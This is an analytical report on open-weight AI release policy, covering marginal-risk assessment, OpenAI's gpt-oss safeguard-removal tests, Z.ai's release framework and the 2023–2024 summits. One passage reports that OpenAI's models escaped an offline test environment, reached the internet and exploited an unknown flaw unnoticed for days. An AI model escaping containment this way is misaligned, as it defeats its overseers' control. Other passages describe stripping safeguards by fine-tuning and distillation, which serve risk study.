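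The contrast is slightly overstated for software, because many users never install patches and attackers can target them. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and to increase attacks on known but unpatched flaws. In biology, defence can begin before anyone is ill. Özcan and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more rigorously, which could stop an attacker who has the instructions but not the materials. Amodei fears that a capable model may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, and he wants tests to settle whether this prediction is right. If it is, even a very good vaccine programme would start months or years behind.

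Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which may be harder to change than software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch or would really want to. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to listen in on calls and would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

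Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not weigh the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which they accept could outweigh the harm. Their conclusion is about AI research in general, so it doesn't settle whether releasing a particular model would make misuse worse.

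### Getting the benefits another way

Seger and colleagues take the benefits of openness more seriously than their critics sometimes acknowledge. They examine three benefits, asking how much publishing the weights contributes to each and what else might achieve it.

| Benefit | What publishing the weights contributes | Less risky ways to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Most for complex safety problems, less for simple bugs | Vetted auditors, deeper access for researchers, staged release, rewards for reporting faults |
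| Faster progress | A lot for new applications, less at the frontier, where money, chips and talent are scarce | Downloads for vetted partners, research collaborations, large prizes for safety breakthroughs |
| Wider control | A good deal over how people adapt and use models, little over how society governs them | Citizens' assemblies, democratically selected oversight boards, regulation, sharing of exceptional profits |

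Some of these substitutes are fairly convincing. For example, a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons could be restricted to a few designated users while everyone had access to the medicines. There is less evidence that others work. When OpenAI offered the public $20,000 in prizes for reporting problems with ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but they seemed to add little to what its own testers already knew.

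Most of these schemes depend on somebody giving permission, which Seger and colleagues recognise as a weakness. A developer might choose a friendly auditor, or favour researchers who help its business. Even an honest arrangement can leave academics with "independence by permissions", in which they work freely but only on questions their access allows. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that an independent body, perhaps a government one, should decide who gets access, and that governments should consider making audits compulsory for large and potentially dangerous models. They also want testers to be able to fine-tune a model before its release, because outsiders will do so afterwards.

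A government can withdraw permission, as the US government did in June 2026 when it limited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later. Foreign researchers who had relied on the closed models now had a reason to prefer a model they could keep.

Control over the model is probably the hardest benefit of open weights to replace. An auditor with deep access can do much of the testing that open weights allow, but a citizens' assembly doesn't give a hospital or a small country its own copy of a model. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power.

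### What Amodei proposes

On 27 July 2026, three days after Nvidia and its allies published their letter defending open weights, Anthropic published Amodei's reply. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei answered that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and described those without dangerous abilities as a public good that costs only the computing power to run it.

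He said that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not address either of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. The second is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue things their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to the second danger because developers lose control of them. But the ban would apply to legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists.

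Amodei supports three measures instead:

- *Chip controls.* The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling.
- *Action against distillation.* Governments should deter companies from training their models on huge numbers of answers from somebody else's, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones.
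- *Mandatory safety tests.* Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before its release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei wants tests to establish whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he does not want governments to assume the danger in advance. He mentions work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it also has an interest in preventing them.

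The same tests would affect open and closed models differently, however. The developer of a closed model with dangerous knowledge might pass by showing that filters and monitoring keep users from getting that knowledge. The developer of an open model would have to show that it is safe even after someone removes its safeguards. Two models with identical abilities could therefore get different results. This may well be the right outcome, but it explains why some supporters of open weights see mandatory testing as effectively a ban, at least for the strongest models.

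Tests before release also matter more for open models, because only a closed model's release can be reversed. In June, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei calls for binding AI safety rules amid IPO push*. Seger and colleagues warn that users sometimes discover new abilities in a model many months after its release, so even a good test beforehand may miss some of them.

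### Closed models also leak and do harm

Many people who worry about open models took the attack on Hugging Face as support for their view, although it also showed that closed models are not safe. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an offline test environment, got onto the internet and used a previously unknown flaw, and that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. By common estimates, open models were three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack, so anyone might soon be able to download something as capable.

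Both readings are reasonable. Keeping the weights private was not enough, but OpenAI could find the models responsible and shut them down. No company could have done that if a stranger had been running a downloaded copy.

Theft is a more serious objection, because a thief can copy a stolen model as easily as a published one. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, and cited the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. But Meta had already given those weights to outside researchers, so that leak is better evidence about gated downloads than about weights that never leave the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* doubted that data centres could resist the most capable attackers, but those are mainly states, and a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Such a theft would still be harmful, but it would give a dangerous ability to one more government rather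 than to everyone.

Customers can misuse closed models too, and the developers don't always catch them. PPC Land describes a footnote in which Amodei admits that Anthropic often can't identify the accounts behind large-scale distillation until they have copied a great deal, because they use many fake identities. Some of the companies that distill models this way then publish open weights, so a closed model's abilities can reach the public that way too.

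A closed developer can therefore make misuse harder and correct some of its mistakes, but it can't promise that nobody will steal or abuse its models. Poor security at closed developers is a weak reason to release model weights openly. The sensible response is to demand better security from those developers, and Amodei's June proposal would require companies to secure their weights.

### Who profits from the argument

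The other common objection is that the companies making this argument sell closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which then eliminate start-ups and open models. In July Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also notes that these companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models.

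The suspicion is reasonable. Seger and colleagues themselves warned in 2023 that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. Two of Amodei's three measures, on chips and distillation, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whatever his intentions. Large companies can also afford compulsory tests more easily than small ones.

The exemption for less capable models answers part of this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the structure is right, but adds that AI laboratories should not decide alone where to draw the line. Anthropic has also supported rules that would burden it. In Massachusetts it endorsed a version of a bill that required independent tests every six months, public reports of the findings and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Neither the exemption nor Anthropic's support for such rules proves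 good faith, since a rich company can pay for tests that would ruin a poorer one.

Better evidence comes from Z.ai, a company that profits from openness. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before. Z.ai was not protecting the business of a closed rival, and the delay gave its competitors two more weeks.

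Z.ai still chose to publish GLM-5.3. In late September Anthropic released a report arguing that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

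## The case for judging each release by the risk it adds

Many researchers would judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing models and tools. They think that neither open nor closed models are safer in general. A model that only translates recipes doesn't make anyone more able to do harm, while one that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus might add a great deal of risk.

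Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for estimating the risk a release adds in 2024, and the US Commerce Department took a similar approach in a report that year. Several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but they did not conclude that release is always safe. They complained that people argued about the danger of open models without saying what they were comparing them with. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. Two studies from that time found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. Those models are long out of date, but anyone testing a newer one still has to compare it with what an attacker could find without it.

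### Six steps, and one misuse worked through

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step method from computer security, where analysts describe the possible attacks and attackers before deciding what to protect. They applied it to several misuses, including making sexual images of real people without their consent.

1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to commit it and the resources they have. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of celebrities and of people they know.
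2. *Establish the existing risk.* People have long made such images with Photoshop. Before open image generators existed, users of a single Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Attempts to keep the software itself away from abusers are unlikely to be enough, because it is available from so many places.
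4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Users can adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the adapted version, people with no expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed developers can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily get around the blocks. Several real incidents had already caused clear harm.
5. *Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk.* Many image generators run on a laptop or even a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Authorities and platforms can still act against versions made for this purpose, and against the images.
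6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Better safeguards in future models would not affect the ones people already have, and moderators cannot see images shared on encrypted services.

The researchers concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but little in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for that search, defenders could use the same AI on systems they knew better, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. But they stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By August 2026 Z.ai was holding back an open model because of its skill at finding such flaws. A finding of low marginal risk can therefore become outdated, and the sixth step is useful because it records what would make it so.

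Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

It doesn't show that they haven't, either. The method has no rule for what to do when evidence is missing, so people can agree on all six steps and still disagree about whether a developer should be free to publish until somebody demonstrates harm.

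The method also cannot weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* tries to weigh risks against benefits for models that could greatly help people make biological weapons. It argues that publishing them would lead to a high expected number of deaths while defences such as screening DNA orders remain weak, and that this would be a net harm unless open release also helped with some larger problem.

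### Added to what?

In established fields, risk managers estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, both before and after adding safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where many developers estimate only the difference from some baseline. They do this because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them, so comparing the danger of two models is much easier than estimating how dangerous either is.

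A difference in risk can mislead when stated as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A developer should therefore say how much harm the extra risk amounts to. It should also say what baseline it used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two main candidates "pre-AI" and "post-AI". The first is a world with only the technology of, say, 2023, and the second includes the most dangerous models already available.

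The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a post-AI baseline moves with each release. Suppose that open models come out one after another, and each raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% over the level left by the one before. Every developer can truthfully report an increase of 5%, which may seem tolerable, but the increases compound. After ten releases the risk is about 63% higher than at the start, and after 20 it is about 165% higher. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

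The sum assumes that defences don't improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5% between releases, it would end up roughly where it began. Such cuts are much more plausible for software than for disease.

A fixed baseline would show the whole 63%, but it would not help the tenth developer much in deciding whether to release, because nine of the models are already public and withholding one more would not remove them. The right comparison is with the latest models when measuring what one release changes, and with a fixed date when judging whether the total has become intolerable. However, each developer is responsible for only a small part of that total, so none of them has much reason to act on it.

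### When one developer's release lowers another's guard

Developers of closed models use moving baselines too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their models with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

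Google DeepMind's framework said the company might lower the recommended security for a model if it was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Under a rule like that, an open release can also reduce the protection around closed models.

The companies reason that safeguards on one model do little good when a less protected model is available. Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if would-be attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt each of these conditions. For instance, someone used to a chatbot may not manage to set up an open-weight model. And if the danger is that a model accidentally gives bad medical advice, each additional careless company exposes more people to it.

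They also compare the companies to the owners of five asbestos mines that employ the same man in turn. If exposure at any two mines is enough to cause cancer, each owner can say the man would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold every owner liable.

*Marginal risk is BS* more bluntly calls the idea an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares a developer to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, which would hardly be acceptable just because other laboratories were equally insecure. The comparison works well for accidents, since each laboratory adds its own chance of a leak, but less well for the deliberate misuse of open models, because an attacker who already has one gains little from a second that is no better. Marginal risk is a fair measure of what releasing the second model adds, but it doesn't justify the decision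 to release the first.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Developers of open models had usually estimated a model's danger by counting how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this method measures the model as released, and attackers can change it.

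The OpenAI team therefore tried to make the most dangerous version that anyone else could produce. They trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a similar model from scratch. After this training, the model refused almost none of the unsafe requests, with no real loss of general ability.

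They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also used OpenAI's own closed model o3 as a rough guide to what an attacker might get by tricking a closed service.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but not by much. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 and roughly level with o3. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and lost on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3 throughout. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most of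 the failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. It did not retrain the other open models in its comparison or give them the same tools, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, and with it the added risk. The tests could also have understated the risk, because the team had fairly little specialist training data and used simple tools. A determined attacker might have got more out of the model than they did.

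Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that shifts as new models are released, under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with the testing, but OpenAI made the decision. Wallace and colleagues admit that the shifting baseline is a problem. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a high or critical level of danger without any clear jump, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High". A new model could then be very dangerous yet add little to the risk from models already published, which would include gpt-oss.

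OpenAI still did much more than most developers. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed testing standards, and most met none.

The tests that do exist are hard to compare, partly because developers often don't say which attackers they are worried about. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests that developers describe the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers publish the plan for a trial in advance. The description would include the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without it, a developer could test what a lone amateur might do with a model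 and present the result as if it applied to a well-funded team.

### What Z.ai did with two weeks

Z.ai also staged its release of GLM-5.3, delaying the weights by two weeks in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then gave more people access, including through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has three Z.ai employees among its authors.

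A delay gives defenders a head start, which improves the answer at the fifth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, but it does not change what people can eventually do with a model. In two weeks, a security team with early access might well use the model to find and patch flaws in its own software. Organisations without early access would gain much less, and those that are slow to install patches might gain nothing. If a model was dangerous because of the information it could provide about biological viruses, a two-week delay would be almost useless.

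### A stricter threshold for open weights

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as a general procedure for such decisions. It applies only to open models that approach or match the best available in some dangerous field. Developers are to judge the risk in four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment*: where and how people will run the model, and what oversight there will be
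- *Threat source*: who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI company
- *Enabling capability*: what the model makes possible, including after a well-resourced group has retrained it
- *Societal resilience*: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better computer security or checks on DNA orders

The first three together determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement.

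Publishing the weights makes the first two dimensions worse, because the developer gives up control over where the model runs and who uses it. A professional team can also remove a model's safeguards once and share the result with everybody, including unskilled users. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Some supporters of open weights fear that mandatory tests would lead to this unequal treatment, but here a company known for publishing its models has accepted it in writing.

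The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even in versions that others have stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users, or offer the model through an API while deciding about the weights |
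| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

If a model turns out after its release to belong in the red zone, the developer can only ask others, such as the sites that host copies, for help.

The four dimensions are sensible, but the fourth is awkward to apply. Tse and colleagues write that whether a model is above or below the threshold may depend on the resilience of the society that receives it, but people everywhere can download published weights. A country with good hospitals and well-defended computers might cope with a release that a poorer one could not, and the developer cannot publish the model in only one of them.

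The framework also measures risk against a moving baseline. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive tests and an outside audit for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones, but only simplified tests and self-regulation for those well below the closed frontier. As closed models improve, an open model of a given ability will qualify for lighter treatment, even though it is no less dangerous. They do recognise that small increases in risk can add up, and advise developers to check periodically whether the threshold should change.

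They also leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. That is debatable, since a developer can shut down its own models, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, but can't shut down copies that other people run.

### Who would decide

Under the framework, developers assess their own models, but those who propose tiered release mostly want somebody else to set the rules. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the general idea, which is to sort models into categories by the harm they might do and decide in advance what a company must do about each category. A company will find it harder to bend a rule to suit a launch date if it adopted the rule before seeing the results.

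Özcan and colleagues apply this to open weights. They think most models could stay open. If a model was above a danger threshold but valuable to science, its developer might let only credentialed researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Or the developer might offer a sandbox, an isolated environment where people can experiment with the model without getting its weights. A few models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and they accept that most of the world would then have no access to those models.

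The sandbox is the safer of the two restricted tiers, because approved researchers who download the weights can leak them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. But a sandbox gives its users none of the independence that makes people want open weights.

Özcan and colleagues would also require developers to provide credible evidence that a model's risks were manageable before publishing it. That evidence may be impossible to get. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, the effect of this requirement would depend on how much doubt the rules allowed. A strict standard would keep the most capable models closed indefinitely, and a loose one would approve nearly any model that had not yet failed a test.

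Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Governments would enforce both. Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal international standards but think these take too long to write. But the institutes have different priorities. In 2025 Britain's concentrated on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications, while the future of the American one was uncertain. The institutes would have to agree at least roughly, because a model that one country blocks can be released in another and be available in both.

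Some developers would rather decide for themselves whether to release a model, and promise to decide carefully. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American company Thinking Machines, commits the company to thorough safety tests, staged releases and support for defenders. The company is also studying whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence.

No government has yet taken release decisions away from developers. According to Zhang, British and American government bodies have recognised that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear procedure for doing it. In August 2026, MacCarthy wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's new voluntary safety review apparently did not cover open-weight models.

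## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024: safety set against openness

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, from 28 countries, the European Union, AI companies, universities and civil society. The summit focused on frontier AI, which in 2023 mostly meant closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Open models were therefore something of a side issue, but delegates discussed them a good deal and disagreed about them.

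### Britain's background papers

The British government published several papers in the week before the summit and said none of them was official policy. One of them, the discussion paper *Frontier AI*, warns that open release, unlike API access, is permanent, and that removing a model's safety features is fairly cheap. But it also calls open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety.

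The paper also mentions two weaknesses of APIs. One is distillation, which the developers of Alpaca, an open model, had used to copy some of GPT-3.5's abilities without its safety features. The other is that an API may take less skill and money to use than a downloaded model, which could make misuse possible for more people.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) grants that closed models are "intrinsically less transparent". It predicts that open models will keep improving, though behind the frontier, and will pose different problems for regulators.

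The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) sets out possible safety practices for leading developers. It says that decisions such as whether to offer a model through an API or open-source it will need significant care as models become more capable. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes paper on emerging processes*, the paper also says that an API gives a developer many more ways to deal with misuse.

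Some participants in the UK government's consultations were more enthusiastic about openness. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's digest of those meetings, reports that they thought open-source AI could give Britain a competitive advantage and expected most practical uses of AI to rely on open models.

### What the delegates signed

The countries at the summit agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern about AI's risks. The declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention open-source or open-weight models. It uses the word "open" once, in a promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions. It gives frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, however they release their models.

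The omission was probably deliberate. A week later, MPs asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, where agreement had been hardest to reach. He named open source first, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript of the hearing, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He called the debate "increasingly polarised" and said the subject had come up in both the communiqué and the roundtables. He also said that the negotiators had to keep the declaration, which both the United States and China signed, "relatively high-level".

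The roundtables went further, according to the UK government's summary of all eight, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). At the one on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, participants credited open models with transparency and with enabling research. But they noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after an open release, and thought this merited "particular concern". They wanted more discussion of how to balance the risks and benefits. Participants in the scientists' roundtable asked for a discussion of open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and added that a model's size mattered. Open-source models were on the agenda for national policymakers, but the summary of that session doesn't mention them.

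The computer scientist Wendy Hall told reporters that there was "no real consensus" at the roundtables she attended, according to a Politico newsletter reproduced by OpenUK (2023), a body representing open technology. She compared the arguments for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, but added that a ban would give all the power to the big companies.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the official record of the whole summit, covers all this in one sentence, in a list of subjects for future meetings. It says that open-source models might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including about safety techniques.

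### Testing a model that anyone will be able to change

On the second day, a smaller group of governments met nine AI developers. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One of these was Meta, which had published Llama 2 that summer. The organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, which Clifford called "an important voice to have at the table" because of its focus on open source.

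The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records an agreement that governments would help to test the next generation of models for serious risks, both before and after deployment. The statement does not distinguish between open and closed models, although testing after deployment is much less useful for an open model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

To deal with the difference, Clifford sensibly proposed to the committee that governments test a model in whatever form the public will receive it. If people will use it only through a chatbot, testers can do the same. If a company plans to publish the weights, testers need the full model, and if users will be able to fine-tune it, testers should fine-tune it too.

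But Clifford also said that the government was not yet asking for weights, because the companies it had access agreements with did not release theirs to the public. Meta did, so to apply the principle to Meta's next model, the government would have needed the weights before the public got them. Nothing in the agreement guaranteed this, and Clifford acknowledged that any company could withdraw from it.

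### Dowden's "very high bar"

The British politicians who spoke to Politico were friendlier to open source than the summit's agenda might suggest. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said he saw tiny start-ups becoming billion-dollar companies within months "off the back of open source", so he thought there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way".

This was an argument about economic growth. Dowden said the government would need a very good reason to limit open models, but he did not say what would count as one, or that open models were safer. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak later made a similar promise, according to Computing's *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess*. On the same day, Britain's new AI Safety Institute open-sourced the software it used to test models.

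At the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit, Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, made the safety argument for openness that Dowden had not, saying that open models are more transparent and reduce the danger of everybody depending on one company's system. She also complained that people at recent party conferences had told her open source needed regulating but could not explain what it was. Peter Cihon of GitHub, the code-sharing site, wanted rules to depend on how risky a use was, regardless of whether the model was open or closed.

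### Mozilla's joint statement

Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on the eve of the summit, and it eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories accept that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can misapply them. But they say the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm.

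They expect openness to help in three ways:

- Independent researchers could study what models can do and what harm they cause.
- Regulators could adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems, and the public could hold developers to account.
- New companies could enter the market, and might pay more attention to responsible development.

The last of these reflects a fear that hasty regulation would concentrate power in a few companies. Mozilla's signatories regarded openness as one of the means to safety, so they refused to choose between the two.

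The statement's signatories were unusually varied. They included staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face and an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, all of whom had a commercial interest in open models. Prominent critics of the technology industry also signed, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Other signatories were the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, and a participant in the summit itself, Marietje Schaake, who chaired its roundtable on AI in society.

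The signatories were such a broad group that they could agree only on general principles. They say they hold different views on how to manage and release open-source AI, and the statement contains no advice on what to do with a model that is too dangerous to publish. The statement answers people who wanted only closed models more convincingly than it answers the British papers, which had already acknowledged that openness helps safety research.

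Mozilla expanded on its position a week later in *A Third Way on AI*, which complains that people had presented AI as a choice between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear". It criticises the summit for relying on companies to regulate themselves, and for hints that governments might license large language models. It also warns that some people were using fear of human extinction to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. It favours combining regulation, competition and open source, and welcomes President Biden's order for a public consultation on open weights.

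Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, made the same case to the US Senate in *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), arguing that openness is a spectrum and that open and closed models can coexist. He wanted every project to meet minimum standards for responsible release, which he distinguished from banning open source over hypothetical harms. He also warned that many companies were using talk of openness as a "facade" for their own interests.

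Surman's examples of the benefits of openness included research that Seger and colleagues had cited to show a danger of publishing weights. The research found that attacks carried over from open models to closed chatbots, which Surman valued because it revealed a weakness in the closed models.

### LeCun and Ng against Hinton and Bengio

LeCun and Ng, who had both signed Mozilla's statement, were meanwhile arguing in public with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on neural networks.

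In late October, LeCun wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would favour their own companies. He said that Hinton and Bengio's warnings of catastrophe were helping people who wanted to ban open AI research. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were encouraging fears of human extinction to get regulation that would damage it. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy.

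Hinton's reply defends his own motives well, but it doesn't show that Ng was wrong about the companies, which could profit from a warning that Hinton sincerely believed. The British government's annex partly supports Ng, noting that many experts who predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. But the annex also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts thought one highly unlikely.

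Hinton and Bengio wanted measures that would have restricted the most powerful open models. In a short paper that month, they and their colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, control access to them and require security that could withstand state-backed hackers. A developer that had published a model's weights could no longer limit access to the model or keep the weights secure.

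The two sides were arguing about both whether AI might cause human extinction and whether developers should publish weights, but the answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy may still oppose publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons, while someone who takes the risk seriously may want weights published because they don't trust three companies to prevent it.

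The countries attending the summit agreed to support the review that Britain had asked Bengio to lead, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. *AI Safety Summit Mulls Risks*, in Ng's newsletter, is fairly positive about the summit. It praises the effort to bring governments, industry and researchers together and "heartily" agrees with Dowden, but expresses concern that exaggerated fears will lead to limits on open source.

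### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and so did several companies known for open models, including Meta, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai.

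AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, gives the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. It also promised to:

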